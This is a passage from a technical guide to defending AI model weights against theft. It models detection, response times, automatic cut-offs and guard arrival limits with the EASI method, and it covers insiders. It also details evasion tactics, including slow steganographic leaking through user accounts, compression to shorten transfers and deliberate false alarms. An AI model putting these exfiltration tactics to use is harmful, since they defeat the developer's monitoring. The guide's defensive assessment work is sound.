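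If the route list gives a task a 50% chance of detection, an assessor should ask where that figure came from. Tests are the best source for a single sensor. Staff can send a harmless dummy file through the gateway, start a marked program that isn't on the approved list, or open a rack, then count how often the right person receives an alarm. Each trial takes little effort, so a site can run many, at different hours and transfer speeds.

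The number of trials limits what the site can claim. If it detects all *n* of them, the lowest detection probability consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence, is:

Lowest supported probability = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Detecting ten out of ten test thefts supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that the detection probability is at least 74%. Supporting a claim of 90% takes 29 detections out of 29. With one miss in 20 trials, the supported figure is only 78%. These figures assume that the trials resemble a real attack and are independent of each other, and copying the same file thirty times at the same time of day is closer to one independent trial than to thirty.

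Exercises test the people as well as the sensors. A hired team attempts the whole route, ideally without warning the staff on duty, and observers record when someone senses, confirms and reports each step. Mandiant recommends measuring how long security staff take to detect and respond to realistic simulations of current attack techniques, including the misuse of legitimate tools. An exercise can expose an alert queue that nobody reads on Sundays, which a sensor test that stops at the alarm would miss. But few sites can afford more than a handful of exercises a year, and detecting the team in five out of five shows only that the detection probability is at least 55%, at 95% confidence. The hired team also has weeks where a state might have years, so a site's performance against the team is an upper limit on its performance against the strongest attackers.

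For those attackers, expert judgment may be the only evidence available. It is the weakest kind, but it is usable if several people who know the site make separate estimates, give ranges and write down their reasons. The analyst should then use the low end of the range in the calculation. Brown and colleagues relied on such judgment in their model of a slow theft, which assumed a 0.1% chance of detection per day. They called the value "highly situational" and expected attackers to adjust their activity to keep it low, so other sites shouldn't reuse it. A site with no tests, exercises or reasoned estimates should enter zero for the chance of detection.

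Even when each sensor has been tested well, how well they work together depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Two monitors that each catch half of all attacks catch 75% between them if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if both miss the same attacks, perhaps because they read the same log. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack is that security controls must be independent of one another. A tester can check for this by disabling one monitor, repeating the trials and seeing whether the other still raises the alarm. The site should repeat the trials whenever it changes a threshold, because the earlier results were measured at the old setting.

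## Stopping the transfer before it finishes

Suppose an attacker has sent out 100 GB of a 125 GB copy when the security team closes the site's main internet connection. The team sees the traffic stop and reports success, but the site also has an uncapped backup link. At 10 Gbit/s, the attacker sends the remaining 25 GB over that link in 20 seconds.

A response succeeds only when the attacker can't make further progress on any route, including routes they haven't used yet. The attacker may have placed a second copy of the weights at another of the developer's sites, or may have an accomplice who can carry out a drive. If the encrypted file has already left and the attacker is now trying to get the key, closing the connection may not help, because someone could carry out a 32-byte key on a slip of paper. Staff should be able to name the action that blocks each route on the route list.

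### Where the hours go

In the rate-limit example, staff needed 12 hours to confirm an alarm and stop the transfer. Those hours might divide up like this:

| Step | Time | What staff are doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirming the alarm | 3 hours | Working through the alarm queue, then ruling out a backup |
| Reaching someone with authority | 4 hours | Phoning managers at night until one answers |
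| Deciding | 2.5 hours | Weighing the evidence against the cost of an outage |
| Acting | 30 minutes | Changing the network settings |
| Verifying | 2 hours | Checking every link for outgoing traffic |

Better network equipment could save at most the half hour in the fourth row.

Suppose instead that the developer lets the senior analyst on duty close the connection after confirming an alarm. Reaching the analyst takes 10 minutes and the decision takes 20, so the total response time falls from 12 hours to 6. Under the 7.7 Mbit/s cap, the 12-hour response ended just as the theft did. The defender now closes the connection 6 hours before the theft would finish.

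The two hours of verification make no difference if the first cut has already stopped the transfer, but if the cut missed a link, the transfer continues during the checks and staff have to act again. The analyst can't know in advance which will happen, so the response time should include the two hours.

Other security rules can slow the response. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* bans wireless devices in the areas that hold the weights, so an engineer working there can't answer a mobile phone. Those areas need a wired phone or an alarm that people inside can hear.

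If the developer rents its machines, the person who can cut the connection may work for the hosting company. Anthropic requires equivalent security controls from partners that run its models. Its published list of these controls includes audit logging and penetration testing but no deadline for cutting a connection. A developer can write such a deadline into the contract and include the hosting company's night staff in its drills.

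### Choosing what to shut off

The speeds in this table are rough assumptions, which a site should replace with times from its own drills.

| Action | Speed once ordered | What it stops | What it can miss | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throttling a link | Seconds to minutes | Fast transfer over that link | Other links, and slow transfer over the same one | Slower service |
| Closing all outgoing connections | Minutes | Transfer over every link on the site's list | Unlisted links and stolen drives | The whole service goes offline |
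| Revoking keys and credentials | Minutes to hours | New logins and further decryption | Open sessions and weights already decrypted | Staff and servers lose access too |
| Isolating or shutting down servers | Minutes to an hour | Activity on those servers | Copies on other machines | Lost computing time |
| Sending guards | 5 to 15 minutes | A thief inside the building | Network transfers | Risk of injury, and the price of a standing force |

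Throttling is the least disruptive action and can give staff time for the others. In the example, the alarm sounds 24 hours into the transfer, when the attacker has 42 GB left to send. Sending the rest takes 12 hours at the cap. If staff cut the rate to a tenth of the cap, it takes 120 hours, which gives them another four and a half days to investigate. The theft continues during that time, though, and the attacker may switch to another link.

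Closing all outgoing connections is the broadest way to interrupt a theft over the network, provided that the site has a complete list of those connections. It can lock out staff who manage the site remotely, so that they cannot check whether it worked or restore service. The site should therefore keep someone in the building who can do both.

Revoking a password doesn't always end sessions already opened with it, so staff need to close those separately. Revoking the key that decrypts the weights stops further decryption, but an attacker who already has readable weights doesn't need the key. While the key is revoked, legitimate servers that restart can't load the model.

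Shutting down servers is most disruptive during training. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a single machine failure can halt a training run that lasts several weeks. Checkpoints limit the loss. If they are saved every 30 minutes, the developer loses at most half an hour of training plus the time to restart. Leaving a server on but cutting it off from the network also preserves the evidence in its memory.

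An attacker who controls the management network could switch the servers back on, so the procedure should include someone who can unplug the cables.

### Automatic cut-off

If the 125 GB file can leave in 100 seconds, only software can act fast enough to stop it. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person has to approve the blocks its systems place on suspicious traffic.

The main objection to automation is false alarms. The middle alarm threshold in the earlier monitoring example produced 32 false alarms a day. If each one took the whole service offline for 10 minutes, customers would be without it for more than five hours a day. Isolating only the server that set off the alarm would reduce the service's capacity by about 0.02%. A developer could easily accept that loss, but a thief who spreads the transfer over many servers would lose access to only a few of them.

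An attacker who learns what triggers the cut-off can also set it off on purpose, perhaps to take the service down or to make staff stop trusting the system. After repeated outages, staff might raise the threshold or turn the automation off, and the attacker could then start the real transfer. Staff should need a second person's approval to loosen the trigger, and should treat repeated false alarms as a possible attack.

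Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions in an AI data center, such as putting a new model into service. Applying that rule to closing a connection would add back the hours that automation saves, and requiring approval from two people would take even longer. In its text on dual authorization, which the SL5 draft reproduces, NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of such delays where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

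A sensible rule lets one person or program close a connection but requires two people to agree to reopen it. A malicious employee could close connections to cause an outage, but the developer can recover from an outage, unlike a theft of the weights. Software can throttle links and isolate single servers automatically, while the analyst on duty decides whether to take the whole service offline. This division works only if the cap on outgoing data is low enough to give the analyst time to decide.

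### How quickly guards must arrive

For physical intrusions, the SL5 draft takes its response limits from US intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes under "open storage", where material is accessible outside containers, and within 15 minutes under "closed storage", where staff lock it in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty.

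A running server hall fits open storage much better, because an ordinary rack isn't an approved container.

The 5-minute limit is less firm than the draft suggests. It applies only where an area lacks "security in depth", meaning outer layers of protection that make it more likely that someone will notice an intruder before they reach the room. Where those layers exist, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2001.43 Storage* allows guards 15 minutes to reach Top Secret material in open storage.

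The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies. Under ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs v15*, a fenced compound with a controlled gate counts as security in depth if the official who accredits the facility agrees. The SL5 draft gives that accrediting role to the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager, so a developer could cite the original ODNI rules and grant itself the longer limit.

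The invented drive theft, which takes 17 minutes in all, shows how much those 10 minutes matter:

| When the alarm sounds | Work the thief has left | Guards with a 5-minute limit | Guards with a 15-minute limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As the thief starts to break in | 17 minutes | Arrive 12 minutes early | Arrive 2 minutes early |
| Once the thief is inside the building | 12 minutes | Arrive 7 minutes early | Arrive 3 minutes late |

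The longer limit is reasonable only if the outer layer raises an alarm. A fence without sensors may meet the definition of security in depth, but it doesn't alert the guards to start their response.

The limits also cover only the guards' arrival. ODNI allows up to 60 minutes for a person cleared to see the material to come and inspect the room. The SL5 draft lets only the most thoroughly vetted staff enter its protected areas without an escort. The site should decide in advance whether guards may enter without an escort during an alarm. If not, it needs enough guards to hold every exit until someone with clearance arrives.

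ODNI's guards treat every alarm as an intrusion until someone has resolved it. This is practical because ODNI allows no more than one false alarm every 30 days in each section of the alarm system. Guards who had to answer 32 false alarms a day would soon stop rushing to respond.

The SCIF rules require intrusion detection only when a room is unoccupied, so staff may leave the motion sensors off in a hall that always has people in it. For SCIFs that operate around the clock in the countries with the highest technical threat, ODNI requires a duress alarm for staff in danger and a response within 5 minutes. A running server hall is more like those facilities than like a locked office, which is another reason for an assessor to insist on a 5-minute response.

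The ODNI specifications date from 2020. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes a 2025 update to the underlying directive as the largest change to SCIF standards in 15 years, so an assessor should check the current edition. The federal regulation still contained both limits in July 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations also applies its storage rules to private contractors that hold classified material, but a developer whose weights aren't classified would be adopting the limits by choice.

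### What remains after a copy has left

Nothing can make stolen weights secret again, but an investigation can show how the attacker got in and whether they can reach the developer's other models. A court can order a known holder to delete the weights, but nobody can prove that no other copies exist, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to obey.

Notifying governments is more useful if done quickly. If the attacker needs three weeks to get the stolen model running, as in the earlier example, governments and companies could use that time to prepare, for instance by repairing software flaws that the model might find. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the government 12 weeks after the access. With the same delay, a warning about the theft would arrive nine weeks after the stolen model started running. Developers should decide before any theft whom to warn and who may send the warning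 before the investigation is complete.

### Timing the response

The SL5 draft includes a NIST control, SC-7(10), that requires organizations to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests. Each organization chooses how often to test, and the draft doesn't suggest a frequency. The control doesn't require organizations to time their response. A site could comply by testing once every few years, during working hours, and showing only that its monitor detects a test file.

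Testers can learn much more by sending a harmless 125 GB file and continuing until someone stops them. Observers should record when the first signal appears, when the alarm reaches someone, when that person confirms it, when someone orders a response, when the last byte leaves and when staff confirm that every route is closed. Recording all these times separates detection lag from response time and prevents a site from making its response look faster by measuring from a later point.

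Some of these unannounced tests should take place at night and on public holidays. One or two people need to know about them in advance so that they can stop a test if it threatens the real service and keep staff from calling the police. A discussion exercise, in which managers say when they would cut the connection, measures how long they take to decide but not how long the cut takes. To limit disruption, the site can practice the cut on one link at a time during quiet hours.

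The slowest response time in tests is safer to plan around than the average. If four tests take 3, 4, 5 and 11 hours, the average is just under 6 hours, but an attacker who needed 6 hours to finish would have succeeded in one of the four. If the slow response happened on a Sunday night, a real attacker can choose to attack then. Even the slowest time is not an upper limit, because after ten tests that closely resemble a real attack, there is still about a 9% chance that the next response will be slower than all ten.

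Anthropic says it runs simulated attacks and hires outside testers, but its 2025 report gives neither their results nor a response time for an attempted theft of weights. It gives a response time, "days to weeks", only for strengthening its filters after someone finds a way around a model's safeguards. Hugging Face took two days to end the July attack after noticing it, which is a more relevant figure but comes from one incident at a different kind of company. An assessor should ask for the site's own test records and, if it has none, arrange a test before accepting any response time.

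## Calculating whether the defender acts in time

A site that has tested its sensors and timed its response can combine the results with its list of the thief's tasks to estimate how often it would stop a theft. Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), a method Bennett published in 1977, does this for one route at a time.

### The EASI formula

Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, give the mathematics in full. For each task on the route, the analyst enters a detection probability, an average time and a standard deviation. Three more numbers describe the response: its average time, its standard deviation and the chance that the alarm gets through to the responders. The formula uses these symbols:

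- *P(Dᵢ)* is the chance that the defender detects the attacker at the start of task *i*.
- *P(C)* is the chance that news of the detection reaches the people who respond.
- *P(Aᵢ)* is the chance of an alarm at task *i*, which equals *P(Dᵢ)* × *P(C)*.
- *P(R|Aᵢ)* is the chance that the response takes effect before the theft is complete, if the alarm sounds at task *i*.
- *P(I)* is the probability of interruption for the whole route.

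For a route with three tasks:

*P(I)* = *P(A₁)* × *P(R|A₁)* + [1 − *P(A₁)*] × *P(A₂)* × *P(R|A₂)* + [1 − *P(A₁)*] × [1 − *P(A₂)*] × *P(A₃)* × *P(R|A₃)*

The first term covers attackers whom the defender notices at the first task and stops in time. The second covers those who get past the first task unnoticed but set off an alarm at the second, and the third covers those who get past both. Each additional task on a longer route adds another term of the same kind.

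To find *P(R|A)*, the analyst looks at the time to spare, which is the time the attacker still needs minus the response time. Its average is μ and its standard deviation is σ. Bennett and Sasser assume that all the times follow bell curves and don't affect one another. In that case, σ² is the sum of the squared standard deviations of the response and of every task the attacker has left, and:

*P(R|A)* ≈ e^(1.7μ/σ) ÷ (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

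Here e is the constant 2.718. The result is within about one percentage point of the exact bell-curve value. If the attacker's remaining time and the response time are equal on average, μ is zero and the chance that the response arrives in time is 50%. The chance is 85% if the defender has one standard deviation to spare and 15% if the defender is one standard deviation short.

In its 2007 course, Sandia National Laboratories taught a simpler version, which uses fixed delays and a reliable response time taken from the site's plans. An alarm is then either in time or too late, so *P(R|A)* is 1 up to and including the critical detection point and 0 after it. The formula shrinks to:

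*P(I)* = 1 − [1 − *P(A₁)*] × [1 − *P(A₂)*] × … , stopping at the critical detection point

Bennett and Sasser place every sensor at the start of a task. If a sensor would detect an intruder partway through a task, they split the task at that point. In one of their examples, a camera is likely to spot an intruder about halfway across open ground, so they divide the crossing into two tasks and put the camera at the start of the second. If a traffic monitor reports only once an hour, an analyst should likewise split the transfer of the weights into its first hour and the rest.

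Second, the analyst has to know what the site's detection figures already include. If a detection probability counts only confirmed alarms that have reached someone who can act, it already includes communication, so *P(C)* is 1. If it comes from sensor tests that count only signals, the analyst also needs the probability that staff recognize the signal as an attack and the probability that they get the message through. Sandia National Laboratories lists recognition as a separate probability in its 2014 training slides.

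### A network theft with fixed times

Suppose an intruder has just got into the network of a site that holds the 2 TB model. The intruder has three tasks left. The numbers are invented, and the detection probabilities are for confirmed alarms, so *P(C)* is 1.

| Task | Time | Chance of detection at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving through the internal network | 24 hours | 0.3 |
| Gaining read access to the weights | 4 hours | 0.4 |
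| Sending the weights out | Depends on file size and speed | 0.8 |

The defender needs 8 hours to confirm an alarm and stop the transfer. An intruder who sets off an alarm at the start of the first task has over 28 hours of work left, so the defender stops the theft with 20 hours to spare. An alarm at the second task leaves only about four and a half hours, which is too late. The probability of interruption is therefore the probability of detection at the first task, 0.30. The 80% chance of noticing the transfer does not raise it, because sending out 2 TB at 10 Gbit/s takes only 27 minutes.

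If the site then caps outgoing data at 100 Mbit/s, the transfer takes 44 hours and an alarm at any of the three tasks comes in time. The intruder succeeds only by avoiding detection at all three, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.084. The probability of interruption is therefore 0.92.

But an intruder who can shrink the weights 16-fold has only 125 GB to send, which takes 2.8 hours under the same cap. An alarm at the second task then leaves 6.8 hours, less than the 8-hour response time. The probability of interruption falls back to 0.30, the same as without the cap, even though the cap allows only a hundredth of the original bandwidth.

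The cap matters again if the site responds faster. The last two rows of the table assume the site can confirm an alarm and cut the connection in 10 minutes.

| Response time | Speed | Data sent | Transfer time | Critical detection point | Probability of interruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours | 10 Gbit/s | 2 TB | 27 minutes | Start of internal movement | 0.30 |
| 8 hours | 100 Mbit/s | 2 TB | 44 hours | Start of transfer | 0.92 |
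| 8 hours | 100 Mbit/s | 125 GB | 2.8 hours | Start of internal movement | 0.30 |
| 10 minutes | 100 Mbit/s | 125 GB | 2.8 hours | Start of transfer | 0.92 |
| 10 minutes | 10 Gbit/s | 125 GB | 100 seconds | Start of read access | 0.58 |

In the last row, the 10-minute response is too slow if the alarm sounds at the transfer, which lasts 100 seconds, but fast enough if it sounds at either of the earlier tasks.

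The 0.92 probability of interruption in the second row depends on detecting the transfer early. The transfer lasts 44.4 hours and the response takes 8, so the alarm has to sound within the first 36.4 hours. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the transfer is over, the third sensor no longer contributes to the probability of interruption, which falls to 0.58. An assessor who sees a detection probability of 0.8 for a transfer should ask how much time the monitor had to detect it in the tests.

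The rows for 125 GB leave out the time the intruder spends compressing the weights inside the data center, so they understate the defender's chances. If compression takes 12 hours, as the earlier route list assumed, an alarm at the read-access task would leave almost 19 hours in the third row, which would now be enough for the defender to act in time. The probability of interruption would rise from 0.30 to 0.58, or to 0.66 if the defender also had a 20% chance of noticing the compression itself. But the 12 hours is a guess, and an attacker with more of the site's computing power might need much less. The site should measure the time on its own machines before relying on it.

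### The same theft with uncertain times

No real intruder takes exactly 24 hours to cross a network. In the worked solutions to *Path Analysis*, the standard deviations are about 30% of each time. Applying 30% to every time in the third row of the table, including the 8-hour response, gives:

| Alarm at the start of | Average time left | Average time to spare (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) | Chance the response is in time | Added to *P(I)* |
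| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal movement | 30.8 hours | 22.8 hours | 7.7 hours | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Read access | 6.8 hours | −1.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Transfer | 2.8 hours | −5.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The probability of interruption is 0.40 with variable times, up from 0.30 with fixed times, although the site is no safer. If the alarm comes at the read-access task, the defender is 1.2 hours too late on average, but about one time in three a quick response or a slow intruder makes up the difference. With fixed times, the defender is counted as too late every time.

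Uncertainty can also lower the result. If the response takes 6 hours instead of 8 and all times are fixed, the alarm at read access comes just early enough for the defender to act, and the probability of interruption is 0.58. With 30% spreads in the times, the probability is 0.50, because the defender has less than an hour to spare and will often be too late. With fixed times, the probability jumps from 0.30 to 0.58 as the response time drops below 6 hours and 47 minutes. An assessor should be suspicious of any site whose rating depends on a response time just below such a threshold.

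The average and the spread have to come from the same tests. A site that plans around its slowest tested response should use fixed times. If it enters that time as an average and adds a spread, half of all responses in the calculation will be slower than the slowest one tested.

A bell curve also fits response times badly, because a response can take much longer than usual but can't take less than zero time. The four test responses in the earlier example took 3, 4, 5 and 11 hours. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation implies a 5% chance that staff respond before the alarm sounds. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) uses the logarithms of task times instead, which rules out negative times and allows for a few very long ones. An analyst who has enough timed tests can skip the curve and calculate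 the share of responses that were shorter than the attacker's remaining time.

The cap sets a minimum transfer time, so a bell curve centered on 2.8 hours includes transfers that are faster than the cap allows. Removing the transfer's spread changes the result in this example by less than 0.01. But on a route where the transfer is the longest task, the analyst should use the minimum time with no spread.

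### Finding out which numbers matter

Bennett and Sasser's 1978 programs let an analyst change one input without retyping the others. In their first example, a saboteur crosses a fence and open ground, then breaks through two locked doors. A camera watching the ground has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur, and a sensor on each door has a 97% chance. The alarm reaches the guards 90% of the time, and they need 4 minutes to respond. The probability of interruption is only 35%, because the saboteur has just 3.6 minutes of work left after the first door. The sensor on that door therefore adds only about 8 percentage points. Raising the camera's detection probability from 30% to 80% increases the probability of interruption to 75%. Halving the guards' response time instead increases it to 91%.

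The table does the same for the theft of 125 GB at 100 Mbit/s with an 8-hour response, changing one input at a time.

| Change | Fixed times | 30% spreads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Internal movement takes 48 hours instead of 24 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chance of detecting the transfer rises from 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chance of detecting read access rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
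| Cap drops from 100 to 50 Mbit/s | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Response takes 4 hours instead of 8 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Chance of detecting internal movement rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A site with this profile would waste money on a better transfer monitor, because an intruder who sets off that last alarm has far too little work left for the defender to respond in time. Spending on slowing movement inside the network would also be a waste, since the defender already has plenty of time to stop an intruder who sets off the first alarm. Halving the cap, halving the response time and doubling the first detection probability all help by similar amounts, so the choice between them should depend mainly on cost.

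Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of combining improvements. With fixed times, halving either the cap or the response time alone gives a probability of interruption of 0.58. Halving both makes the transfer take 5.6 hours against a 4-hour response, so an alarm at the transfer comes in time and the probability rises to 0.92 (0.84 with spreads). The transfer monitor, which made no difference in the table, now raises the probability substantially. An analyst should therefore repeat the test after each improvement. In *Path Analysis*, students do this for an invented nuclear site. A quicker guard response raises the probability from 0.54 to 0.88, and two more minutes of delay at the target raise it to 0.99. Adding a vibration sensor to the fence after that makes no visible difference.

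Computers make it easy to vary all the inputs at once. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014) did this for an attack on a hypothetical nuclear facility. EASI treats the chances of detection and communication as exact numbers. JAEA replaced them with ranges and ran 5,000 trials with values drawn from those ranges, which produced a spread of possible results instead of a single probability. This is worth doing where a site has real evidence for the ranges, because results based on guessed ranges only reflect the guesses.

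Sites often have little test data, so analysts have traditionally entered the worst case for every barrier. Rivera and colleagues object that adding up these worst cases gives an unrealistic total, and that guarding against it can cost more than many sites can afford. They instead start from expert estimates of each time and adjust them as test results come in, so even a few tests are useful. Their objection is weaker for weight theft, since an attacker who fails can try again and one success cannot be undone. It still applies to tasks like crossing an internal network, where assuming zero delay for every untested task could hide which security measure should be tested next.

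An intruder chooses the file size, the hour of the attack and the number of machines, and will choose whatever helps most. For these inputs, the analyst should test the attacker's best choice and calculate how much it changes the result, rather than varying each input evenly in both directions.

### A theft too slow to set off an alarm

EASI suits an attacker who does something noticeable and then tries to finish before the defender responds. An attacker can also avoid setting off the alarm by sending out so little data each day that the traffic stays below the alarm threshold. Such a theft may take months, and each day there is a small chance that someone notices it for another reason, such as an audit or a suspicious account.

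Brown and colleagues model this case. Their attacker already controls a server that answers users, and has opened many ordinary accounts on the service. The attacker hides pieces of the weights in the answers that those accounts receive. The number of days the theft takes is:

*T* = (*M* × *c*) ÷ (*E* × *N* × *s*)

*M* is the size of the model in bits and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft on each day, the attacker succeeds with probability:

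Chance of success = (1 − *p*)^*T*

For a service that sends only text, Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so *M* is 28.8 trillion bits. Each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. The attacker controls at most 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use up to a tenth of the text for hidden data. The attacker can therefore extract at most 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 MB. At a site that caps outgoing data at 83 GB a day, volume alone would not reveal the theft.

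At 600 MB a day, the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, to steal. With 32-fold compression, which Brown and colleagues consider extreme, it takes about 188 days.

| Chance of detection per day | Uncompressed (6,000 days) | Compressed 32-fold (188 days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.25% chance of success | 83% |
| 1% | Practically none | 15% |

The 0.1% figure was assumed earlier, not measured. If the true figure were 1%, the attacker's chance of getting the compressed model would drop from 83% to 15%, so that chance depends as much on this assumption as on anything in the compression experiments.

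The daily chance of detection is also hard to measure. If it were 1%, testers who slowly leaked dummy data for 30 days would still go unnoticed 74% of the time, so that result would be only weak evidence of whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%. Testers would have to go unnoticed for almost 300 days to rule out 1% with 95% confidence. An assessor can still work backwards from a target. To hold the attacker's chance of going undetected for 188 days to 5%, the site needs a daily detection chance of about 1.6%, and the assessor can ask which of its audits and account checks could plausibly achieve that.

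The type of service matters more than the detection chance. If each user also receives one picture a day, the data per user rises 51-fold and stealing the compressed weights takes under 4 days. If the chance of detection is 1% a day, the attacker then succeeds 96% of the time. This assumes that a tenth of a picture file can carry hidden data, a ratio that Brown and colleagues calculated for text and applied to other formats for simplicity.

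As they acknowledge, their model also leaves out how the attacker's speed affects detection. An attacker who uses half as many accounts needs twice as many days. If that also halves the daily chance of detection, the attacker gains nothing, because the chance of going undetected is 83% for both 188 days at 0.1% and 375 days at 0.05%. Going slower helps only if it reduces the daily chance by more than half, which is plausible just above an alarm threshold. Far below the threshold, where a random audit is as likely to catch a small leak as a large one, going faster is better for the attacker. An analyst should therefore try several speeds and use the one that is best for the attacker.

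### Which calculation to use

In EASI, the outcome depends on whether the defender responds fast enough, so the method fits thefts that last minutes to days and produce a definite signal. But in a theft lasting 188 days, whether staff need 10 minutes or 2 days to cut the connection hardly matters. The outcome depends on whether anyone notices the theft at all, and the model by Brown and colleagues reflects this by counting the attack as a failure once it is detected.

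That shortcut is inaccurate when the theft is short. If the attacker can copy out the compressed model in under 4 days and the response takes 2, the defender can stop the theft only by detecting it within roughly the first 2 days. The analyst can account for this by subtracting the response time from *T*, which raises the attacker's estimated chance of success.

For many routes, the calculation requires both methods, because the intruder has to break in before the slow transfer can begin. In the network theft above, the intruder's chance of getting through the first two tasks unnoticed is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. If the intruder then spends 188 days sending out the weights at a 0.1% daily detection chance, the theft's chance of success is 0.42 × 0.83, or 0.35, and the defender's chance of interrupting it is 0.65. At a 1% daily detection chance, the defender's chance rises to 0.94. Multiplying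 the probabilities this way is valid only if the sensors and audits miss attacks independently of one another.

An analyst should run the fast and the slow version of every network route and record the lower probability that the defender acts in time. With an 8-hour response and a 100 Mbit/s cap, that probability is 0.65 for a slow theft at 0.1% a day and 0.30 for a fast theft of the shrunken weights, so the fast theft is the worse case. If the site cuts its response to 10 minutes, the probability for the fast theft rises to 0.92 and the slow theft becomes the worse case.

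### Errors that make a site look safer than it is

The defender acts in time only if the response takes less time than the intruder still needs when detected. Comparing the response with the duration of the whole theft can overstate the margin. Stealing 125 GB at 100 Mbit/s takes nearly 31 hours in total, almost four times the 8-hour response. But 70% of intruders get past the first sensor unnoticed, and after that they have at most 6.8 hours of work left, so a response triggered by a later sensor comes too late.

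Averaging across routes hides the weakest one, as in the earlier example with a 70% average. An analyst can also miss that route entirely, because EASI evaluates only the routes the analyst enters. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, which describes a later desktop version, recommends examining every route at a simple site and using a separate program to find the most vulnerable routes at a complex one.

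Leaving out the time to confirm an alarm can distort the result just as much. Suppose confirmation takes 2 of the 8 hours, and the site reports a 6-hour response because it starts counting when an analyst declares an attack. With fixed times, the result for the 125 GB theft rises from 0.30 to 0.58, though nothing at the site has changed.

Some assessments replace the numbers with words such as "low" and "high". Each step then gets the lowest rating among its parts, and the route gets the highest rating among its steps. In an example from Sandia's 2014 slides, three factors of 0.55 that must all hold are each rated "medium", so the step is also rated "medium", but their product is only 0.17, which is "very low". The slides suggest that the words and the numbers may disagree once there are more than three or four steps.

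ORNL's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology* cautions that calculated results can suggest more accuracy than the data support. The 0.92 in the network example comes from detection probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. If the evidence supports only ranges, such as 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.9, the probability of interruption could be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.97. The site should report that range and plan around 0.78.

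## Adjusting the timeline for insiders and cyber assistance

The intruder in the network example worked alone, but a real one may have help from an employee or a guard, or may already control the system that raises the alarms. Help changes the timeline in only three ways. It can remove or shorten the intruder's tasks, lower the chance of detection during the remaining tasks, or lengthen the response. An assessor can therefore use the same method for every kind of help.

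| Source of help | Tasks removed or shortened | Detection chances lowered | Response lengthened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee with weight access | Breaking in, moving through the network, gaining read access | Reading and copying the weights looks like ordinary work | Little, unless the employee also investigates alarms |
| Guard or technician | Entering the building, reaching the machine | An open rack or a missing drive matches a repair order | A guard can dismiss an alarm or answer it slowly |
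| Hosting-company administrator | Reaching the machines or the management network | The company keeps some of the logs | The developer may have to ask the same company to cut the connection |
| Compromised alarm or logging system | Passing doors, if the same system controls the locks | Every sensor that reports through the system | Staff have to confirm the attack without reliable records |
| Stolen credential | Logging in, and whatever else the account allows | Activity looks like the owner's | Staff may spend hours questioning the wrong person |

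The assessor can fill in the first column using only site records, crossing out each task on a route's row that the person's badge or account already covers. The second column requires tests, because a monitor that catches 16 of 20 test transfers from an unfamiliar account might catch only 8 of 20 from someone who moves large files every week. For the third column, staff can time a response drill with one team member missing or without the logs.

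Cyber assistance also adds a task, because someone first has to break into the alarm system. The assessment should list that break-in at the start of the row with its own time and chance of detection, or it will treat the help as taking no time and carrying no risk of detection. A stolen password is a little less useful to a thief than a willing employee, because its owner may notice a login they didn't make and report it.

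Developers can keep tasks on an insider's timeline by giving fewer people full access to the weights. Many jobs don't require flexible read access to all the weights, and for these RAND suggests interfaces that resist copying. An employee who works through such an interface still has to defeat it to steal the weights, and a test team can measure how long that takes.

Vetting makes a site less likely to employ a thief, but it doesn't change the detection, delay or response times once a thief is inside. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sorts staff into five levels by their access and increases both vetting and monitoring at each level, but only the monitoring belongs in the timeline. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

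### An insider with read access

In the network example with 2 TB of uncompressed weights, a 100 Mbit/s cap and an 8-hour response, the probability of interruption was 0.92. An insider who can already read the weights skips the first two tasks, so only the 44-hour transfer remains. If the insider also sends large files for work, the chance of noticing the transfer might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. An alarm at the start of the transfer would still leave enough time to respond, but the defender has only that one chance to detect the theft, so the probability of interruption drops to 0.40.

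The insider might then destroy the records that staff need to confirm the alarm. If this lengthens the response to 48 hours, the transfer finishes three and a half hours before anyone closes the connection, and the probability of interrupting it falls to zero. The table shows the effect of each change alone and combined, using fixed times.

| What the help changes | Tasks left | Chance of detecting the transfer | Response time | Probability of interruption |
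| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | All three | 0.8 | 8 hours | 0.92 |
| Tasks | Transfer only | 0.8 | 8 hours | 0.80 |
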